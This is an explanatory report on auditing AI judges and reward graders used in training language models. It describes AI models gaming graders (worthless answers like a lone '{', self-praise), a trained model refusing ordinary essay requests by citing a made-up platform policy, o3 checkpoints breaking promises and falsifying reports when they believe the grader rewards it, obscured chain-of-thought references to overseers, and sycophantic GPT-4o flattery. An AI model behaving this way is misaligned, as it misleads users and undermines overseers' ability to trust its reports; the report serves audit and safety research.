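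The choice of statistic can greatly change how closely a judge appears to agree with people. In Dong and Darr's 2026 data, the software gave exactly the same mark as a person 79.6% of the time, with an ordinary kappa of 0.53 and a weighted kappa of 0.763. When they added each response's four marks into a total out of 16, exact agreement fell to 40.1% but weighted kappa rose to 0.872. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, so an auditor should ask for the full table of judge marks against human marks and calculate the others from it.

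Some studies instead report correlation, which can be high even when the judge's marks rarely match the experts'. Such a mismatch would be a serious defect in an exam, but it matters less in training because GRPO ignores a constant difference between the two sets of marks. Correlation across all prompts can still mislead, since a judge may correlate well with the experts just by giving higher marks on easy questions. For training, it is more useful to measure how often the judge and the experts rank two answers to the same prompt in the same order.

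### Pass marks from essay scoring

Testing companies faced the question of how much agreement is enough long before AI developers did. Many of them use thresholds from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

| Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between software and human marks | 0.70 or higher |
| Loss of weighted kappa compared with two human markers | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between average software and human marks | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |

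The reasoning behind the 0.70 threshold is that a scoring model that meets it accounts for roughly half the variance in marks (0.7 squared is 0.49), according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). The thresholds remain in use. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describes a weighted kappa above 0.70 as generally acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million responses to the state's reading and writing tests and reports that every question met a similar set of criteria in a random check.

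Both judges in the worked example would pass the kappa and average-mark tests, even though judge B accepts a fifth of the bad answers. Weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa for accept-or-reject verdicts, so both judges count as strong, and each judge's average mark is only about 0.05 standard deviations from the experts'.

These thresholds suit exams better than AI judges because exams have other safeguards. Texas sent 28% of responses to human markers, whose marks overrode the software's. These included a random sample of about 10% and the responses that the software scored with low confidence. The software also gave zero to essays that mostly copied the question or reading passage. A judge that scores thousands of answers per training round has no comparable human check.

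A better test for a training judge would set a maximum false-positive rate for each serious type of error, and pass the judge only if the top of its margin of error were below that maximum. If the maximum for bad health answers were 10%, judge A would fail, because its true rate could be 14%. The auditor would then need a better judge or a larger sample.

Comparing an AI judge with two human markers is still useful. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that their AI judges agree with people about which of two pieces of creative writing is better 82–83% of the time. That is close to the rate for two people, who agree only about 85% of the time.

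### When experts disagree

Casabianca and colleagues define the true score of a response as the average mark it would receive from many raters. This is a better target for a judge than one person's marks when qualified people often disagree. Suppose two raters' marks have a correlation of 0.64. A judge that predicted the true score perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.80 with either rater, and an auditor might wrongly blame the judge for the disagreement.

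The measure they study, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, allows for this:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting true scores ÷ variance of true scores).

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the judge does no better than giving every answer the average mark. Calculating PRMSE requires several human ratings for at least some of the answers. It can reveal problems that the usual thresholds miss. For one exam question, the researchers found an excellent weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average marks, but a PRMSE of 0.25.

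Averaging raters' scores makes sense when their differences are noise, but much less sense when they want different things. If half of a group of doctors give a blunt answer about weight loss a 1 and the other half give it a 5, the average is 3, a score none of them gave. The auditor should ask the doctors which criterion they disagree on. Evidence may settle a dispute about a fact, but if the dispute is about tone or how much risk to accept, the developer has to make a policy choice, preferably in its model specification. The grader record should name whoever made that choice.

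Where the specification allows both answers, the judge should score them about equally, because even a slight preference for one can steer training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of judges, includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. In one *RubricBench* case, two answers about hydration met every criterion, so the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own, about healthy drinking habits.

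The same benchmarks tend to leave out disputed cases. The reviewers for *RubricBench* removed criteria that were subjective or lacked consensus, and Malik and colleagues were deliberately conservative on safety questions where users might disagree. A high score on either is therefore weak evidence about how a judge handles contested subjects. An auditor should report results on those subjects separately, along with how the experts split.

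### Testing for known biases

A judge with a low error rate can still be consistently biased in one direction. To detect this, the auditor changes one feature that should not affect the verdict, keeps everything else the same and measures how the verdict changes.

| Bias | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the positions of two answers | Share of verdicts that change |
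| Length | Add accurate but useless sentences | Change in score |
| Format | Add headings and bullet points to the same text | Change in score |
| Own output | Have the judge's model and another model paraphrase the same answer | How often the judge prefers its own version when experts see no difference |
| Political lean | Ask mirror-image questions about opposing parties, with equally good answers | Difference in acceptance rates |
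| Demographic lean | Change the user's name, dialect or stated background | Difference in scores and error rates |

To test for order bias, Tan and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picked the first answer would score about 50% in an ordinary test and zero in theirs. This bias affects only judges that compare answers, such as StepFun's judge for open-ended chat, so it doesn't apply to a judge that is given one answer at a time, like the one in the warfarin example.

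*RubricBench* gives some idea of how strongly appearance can mislead a judge. In many of its pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long as the better answer. Without a rubric, seven general-purpose models picked the better answer between 39% and 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These figures don't separate the effects of length, format and tone. They also overstate the problem for ordinary training, because the researchers selected difficult and misleading pairs.

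To test for demographic lean, Dong and Darr calculated every agreement statistic separately by gender, for Māori and Pacific students, and by socio-economic group. They also checked whether the gaps between groups' average marks were similar under software and human marking. They found no substantial differences in agreement between groups. Overall, the software marked slightly lower than people, by 0.07 points. These results are reassuring about that essay marker, but a chatbot's judge does a different job, so an auditor would have to repeat the analysis on it. The same applies to every row of the table, because the size of a bias in one judge is a poor guide to its size in another.

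A judge's general bias towards the trained model's answers does no harm, because it raises every score in a group equally. But if the judge gave higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing, training would gradually pull the model towards the judge's style.

### Checking that the judge follows its criteria

A judge may also ignore the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. In a regression, the five criterion scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and as much as 90% for a small DeepSeek model that did not reason before answering.

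These are old models, and some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in each subject, and a single regression across all subjects would count such adjustments as unexplained. The scores for most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, which is harder to justify. The judges apparently based all five scores on one general impression.

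An auditor can run the same regression on any judge that gives both criterion scores and an overall mark. In a system like the warfarin example, software adds up the points, so the judge cannot depart from the formula. But the judge's overall impression of an answer can still affect its score on each criterion. To test for this, the auditor can edit a good answer so that it fails one criterion and check that only that criterion's score changes.

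*RubricBench* separates the quality of the rubric from the judge's ability to apply it. The researchers gave each model the same pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with one that people had written from the question alone.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
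| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics the models generated, and generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap. The automated methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people considered essential. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 would amount to in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge using the model's rubric accepted an answer that assumed 3% and rejected the one that asked for the rate.

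Model-written rubrics performed better in the Scale AI experiment, where the model had reference answers to work from. An auditor should therefore find out what information the rubric writer had.

Even with human rubrics, the best judge reached only about 85%. Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguous pairs, and some from judges that identify a failure but then disregard it. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. For requirements like this, software can set the score to zero whenever the judge marks the criterion as unmet.

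Simple grading can be more accurate than elaborate grading. Dev and colleagues tested five grader setups on essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models produce harmful content. A single plain rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to their baseline graders, and did better than splitting the task into many criteria or having software optimise the prompt. They advise checking any grader against experts in the field before using it.

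### What public benchmarks can add

Public benchmarks are an easy way to reject a bad grader. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas. On most, the grader must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best grader in the published results, a small reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic but 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

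Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict anything useful. For each of 113 graders, they had a model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one the grader scored highest. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were much less informative when the researchers used 17 reward models for actual training. Among reward models closely related to the trained model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Reward models built from a different starting model often produced poor results despite high scores. The researchers conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

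Benchmarks can also inherit the faults they are supposed to detect. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, about a quarter of the total, two language models labeled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers spot-checked the results. A judge that made the same errors as those models would get credit for them.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one version of a judge doing one job. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, prompt, rubric or scoring formula, or uses the judge on a new subject. After rebuilding its essay-scoring software, ACT (2026), an American testing company, repeated the studies it had published on the earlier version. Texas retrains its scoring software on responses from each new round of tests so that it reflects how pupils currently write, and holds back some of the responses to check the result.

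A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older models' answers to difficult maths problems. Those models solved about 25% of the problems on the first try. The judges then graded answers from newer models, which solved about 45%. Every judge did worse on the newer answers, across three base models and three training methods.

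Retraining the judges on the newer models' answers improved their accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training was at least part of the cause. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The retrained judges were nearly as accurate as before on the older answers, and some were more accurate. The study covers only maths and judges with specialised training, so the results might differ for a general-purpose model working from written instructions.

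The same problem could arise within a single training run, since the run is meant to improve the model whose answers the judge grades. A test on answers from the first day may be a poor measure of the judge's accuracy on answers from the last day. The auditor should therefore have experts label new answers from several points in the run.

An auditor should also retest a judge after small edits to its rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such edits can shift a judge's preferences on some kinds of prompt without lowering its benchmark score, and that a model trained on the judge's verdicts can pick up the shift. The auditor should have the judge score the same answers under the old and new rubrics, using answers to every kind of prompt it grades, and have experts read a sample of the verdicts that changed. The auditor should be more concerned by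 twenty changes that all favour the more cautious answer than by fifty with no pattern.

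## Testing what a grader's errors do to the trained model

A judge can agree with experts on 99% of a test sample and still train a bad model. The test covers only answers collected in advance, but training searches for answers the judge wrongly rewards and makes the model produce them more often. A mistake too rare to show up in the test can dominate the model's output within a few hundred training steps, so an auditor has to test the judge together with the model it trains.

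### Which errors do damage

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders, most of them in mathematics and code. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

A random error has nothing to do with the content of an answer, so the model cannot learn to cause it. Random errors mostly slow training down. To a first approximation, they multiply the strength of the training signal by

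J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that the grader rejects. Judge A in the earlier example accepted 10% of bad answers and rejected 5% of good ones, so its J is 0.85. For judge B, J is about 0.78. If all their errors were random, the model would learn the right lesson from either judge, a little more slowly. At zero it would learn nothing, and below zero it would learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J only 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a standard test, against 76% with correct grading. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance varies.

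Judge A's errors, however, were systematic. It accepted 30% of the bad answers that left out a safety warning, so a model trained on its grades can learn to leave out warnings.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such systematic errors in controlled experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger word that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little extra reward.

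Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that most experiments inject errors artificially, and instead studies errors already present in a deployed set of software tests. In one study of such tests, according to Gupta and Joshi, the errors inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The model did not learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the tests accepted.

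### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

An auditor can estimate in advance which flaws a model is likely to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from Columbia University, combine two measurements into a number they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern.

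Exposure is the number of times per step that the model would initially earn a reward for the pattern. Suppose each step has 256 answers. If a pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge wrongly rewards it 61% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. If the judge wrongly rewards a second pattern 90% of the time, but that pattern appears in only 1% of answers, its exposure is about 2.3. An auditor who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, but the model should exploit the first one sooner.

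To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct but did not affect training.

The researchers chose 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare assertion that the answer is correct. They submitted each one to the judge as the answer to each of 471 problems to measure the judge's false-positive rate on it. They also collected 4,000 answers from the starting model, about 5% as many as a training run produces, to see how often the model wrote each kind. They recorded every exposure score before training began.

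The model almost never wrote such answers on its own; only 19 of 174,760 early responses fitted any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore taught it to write them by first fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that no pattern was always the most common.

The experiment had 36 main runs with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest share of the model's answers in 2.

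The judges' overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but on hard problems the model exploited it from all three starting points. Researchers had developed that judge from an older one that was 93.3% accurate, which the model exploited from only one starting point. The newer judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older one.

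In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns at a time. They chose pairs for which ranking by exposure gave a different order from ranking by one of its two components. The table shows one run from each pair. In every case, the model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of answers | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
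|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| | Says the answer can be proven, without proving it | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
| | "Thought process:" and nothing else | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Says the answer can be proven, without proving it | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
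| | Poses as a system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | – |

Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In three of the six runs, the other pattern later took over, even though its exposure had been as low as 0.9. Once worthless answers of one kind fill most of a group, the model gains by switching to another kind that the judge accepts even more often.

The researchers also simulated a repair by repeating four runs with one pattern always rejected. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the model still exploited the pattern it had exploited in the original run. In the other two they blocked the pattern the model had exploited, and it moved on to a different one after a delay of 10 or 20 steps. A developer that fixes one flaw should therefore recalculate the exposures.

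### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the exploitation happened on problems that the starting model usually got wrong. The GRPO calculation explains why. If the judge accepts a fraction *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) ÷ 8*q*).

Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted roughly 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage (its weight in the training update) of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. A worthless answer that fooled the judge was often one of the few rewarded answers to a hard problem, so it had about 2.6 times as much effect on the model as an accepted answer to an easy problem.

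The judge must also accept a pattern more often than it accepts the model's average answer, or training will discourage the pattern. One of the four predictions in the repair test failed because the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the two rates. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

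### Limits of the Columbia study

The study trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, for 300 steps on mathematics. The researchers planted the patterns, which replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. A larger model may discover tricks nobody has thought of, and an auditor can't calculate the exposure of those patterns.

Every run also used 256 answers per step, so the study doesn't show how exposure works in larger runs. With 4,096 answers per step, as at StepFun, the same pattern would earn 16 times as many rewards per step, but each update would average over 16 times as many answers. The larger number wouldn't change the ranking of patterns, but it might change the exposure at which they become dangerous. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat 1.92, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs, as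 a safety threshold.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges of open-ended answers usually have subtler flaws than accepting a lone bracket. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such flaws by adding a bonus to a rubric judge's score when an answer contained features such as particular words or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

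One proposed remedy is a judge that reasons before it scores. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, used each small judge to train other models, then had the reference judge score those models' outputs. The table shows agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

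| Small judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

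Agreement barely predicts the outcome of training here. The two judges with four billion parameters differ in agreement by less than one point, yet training with them produced very different results. The first three judges kept giving their models close to the maximum score of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell.

The models in the last two rows scored well, but their answers were bad. After 1,100 training steps, one of them refused a request for an essay on personal habits. It cited a platform policy that did not exist, added text suggesting that its response had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, without success. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard, where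 the model scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

Reasoning judges are therefore not a sufficient safeguard, at least in this form. The small judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning, so they may well have copied its blind spots, which would make the reference judge a poor check on them.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A model may also learn to seek reward in general, beyond any particular trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards the same behaviour the developer wants.

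The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then took a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

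The researchers tested saved versions, or checkpoints, from the training of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint also followed the grader more than the early one did in tests of coding style, but its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Outright cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks, the average gap in a test of coding style grew from 33 to 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it grew only from 2 to 15.

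These figures come from checkpoints that had received no safety training, not from the o3 that OpenAI released, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The result is still a problem for auditors. If a model keeps its promises because it predicts that honesty earns reward, it will do well in an audit but may behave differently where it predicts no grading.

Reading the model's chain of thought helps only partly. OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that some o3 checkpoints referred to graders and overseers by odd names such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which staff identified only after extensive manual review. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, the share of samples that included reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% at a late checkpoint to 2.7% at release, while bad behaviour fell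 from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

### What to ask for before training

The auditor should ask for an exposure estimate for each judge that will strongly influence training. The developer can start its list of patterns with published tricks and faults from earlier runs. For a judge with a rubric, it can add three common mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found by sorting 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or covered the general topic without making the specific point. In the warfarin example, an auditor could submit answers that mention bleeding without saying that ibuprofen raises the risk.

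The developer should then use the actual training prompts to measure how often the judge accepts each pattern and how often the starting model produces it, and report results for the hard prompts separately. Larger runs need larger samples. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 answers, its true share is probably below 0.075%. At that rate, it would appear in at most 0.2 answers per step in the Columbia study, but in up to three per step in a run like StepFun's.

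### A second grader held out of training

During training, the most useful check is a second grader whose scores never affect the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses both graders to score the model's answers to a separate set of prompts every 20 steps, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a warning sign. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then 0.80, while the second grader's goes from 0.40 to 0.50 and then 0.48. The initial gap of 0.10 may only mean that the second grader is stricter, but its growth to 0.32 suggests that the model is learning to get higher scores from the training judge without giving better answers.

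Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three judges on their panel rejected. On medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end or very near it, so someone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. Yet the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

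The second grader needs to be as independent of the first as possible, though the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that this is difficult. It should come from a different model family and should not have supplied the labels or reasoning used to train the first judge. A panel helps less than its size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A developer that repeatedly uses the second grader to choose between versions of its model will start to favour versions that the grader overrates. The auditor should therefore have another grader that the developer hasn't used.

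At least one outside grader should work without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that panel members given the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel members preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a better judge could not have corrected the imbalance.

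### Human spot checks and saved checkpoints

People should also read some of the answers. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The auditor should add to that sample the highest-scoring answers and those on which the two graders disagree most.

Readers should compare answers from early and late in the run, because one polished answer can look fine even if hundreds of others open the same way. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an AI agent that compared different stages of training found roughly when the exploitation began in all six affected runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Such an agent can reduce the reading, but it has been tried only on single, planted flaws, and it could miss the same errors as the judge.

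To test for reward-seeking, an auditor needs saved checkpoints and permission to fine-tune copies of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues argue for auditing checkpoints during training as well as after deployment. The full method takes a lot of fine-tuning, with 36 copies per checkpoint for the coding-style tests alone, but an auditor could start with one pair of beliefs and two checkpoints, one early and one late.

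Finally, before the run, the developer should decide how large a gap between graders, or how many suspicious answers, would make it pause training. By the time a problem appears, the training judge's score will probably be at its highest yet, and the team will be reluctant to stop.

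## Tracing a fault in a released model back to its grader

Some faults get past every test before and during training, and people discover them only after release. An investigator then has to work backwards from the odd behaviour to whatever rewarded it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published accounts of rewards that went wrong, but the accounts differ greatly in how firmly they establish the cause and the effect.

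### The goblins in ChatGPT

The most complete account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked colleagues to add both to the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time, because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

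A few months later, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5). OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the word had simply become fashionable online.

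This narrowed the search but did not yet implicate a grader. The instructions for the Nerdy personality told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the world's strangeness, so it might have mentioned goblins just by following these instructions. But the word "goblin" seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI's staff suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions.

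To check, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out from the others. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers that contained either word.

Comparing answers to the same task is the right method because, in GRPO and similar methods, a model learns from the differences between them. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt and two mention goblins. If a grader's scores average 0.72 for those two and 0.66 for the other six, the uplift for goblins is 0.06. An investigator can calculate this for every grader on thousands of prompts and look for one whose uplift is consistently positive. The training logs must record each grader's score separately, because an investigator can't tell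 from the total reward which grader was responsible.

The 76.2% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. A grader with no preference about goblins would show a positive uplift in about half of the datasets by chance. If the figure means 16 out of 21, such a grader would reach at least that share about 1.3% of the time, and someone who compared dozens of graders might well find one like that by luck. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the grader could have been rewarding the playfulness. An auditor could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and having the grader score it again.

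Goblins also appeared for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. To explain this, OpenAI staff tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only when the instructions were present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses generated without the instructions.

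Later training could then reinforce the tic. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a tic in the rewarded answers can end up in those examples and become more likely in the next round of answers. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

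OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

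OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training. A firmer test would be to repeat part of the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether references to goblins still spread. OpenAI does not report doing this. The test would hardly be worth the expense for a harmless tic, but it would be for a medical model that had stopped warning about drug interactions.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

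A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault in days, because the behaviour was much easier to notice. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Sycophantic models have since been the subject of lawsuits.

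The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

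Changes that are safe separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary grader scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Each signal added takes a quarter of the total weight from the primary grader. The candid answer still scores higher overall if one signal is added, but the flattering answer scores higher if both are.

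| Reward used in training | Weight of primary grader | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Primary grader only | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| One new signal added | 0.75 | +0.075 |
| Both new signals added | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Training encourages candour with either signal alone but flattery with both, even though the primary grader has not changed. An auditor who retested that grader would find nothing wrong. The auditor should therefore score a sample of answers with the combined reward, before and after any change of weights, and have people read the pairs of answers whose ranking has reversed.

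OpenAI's explanation is less conclusive than its account of the goblins. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part", but does not give the weights or compare rewards as it later did for the goblins. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. That comparison seems fair for its coverage of the release process, but the statement identifies a likely cause without proving it.

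Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its results on standard tests generally looked good, none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

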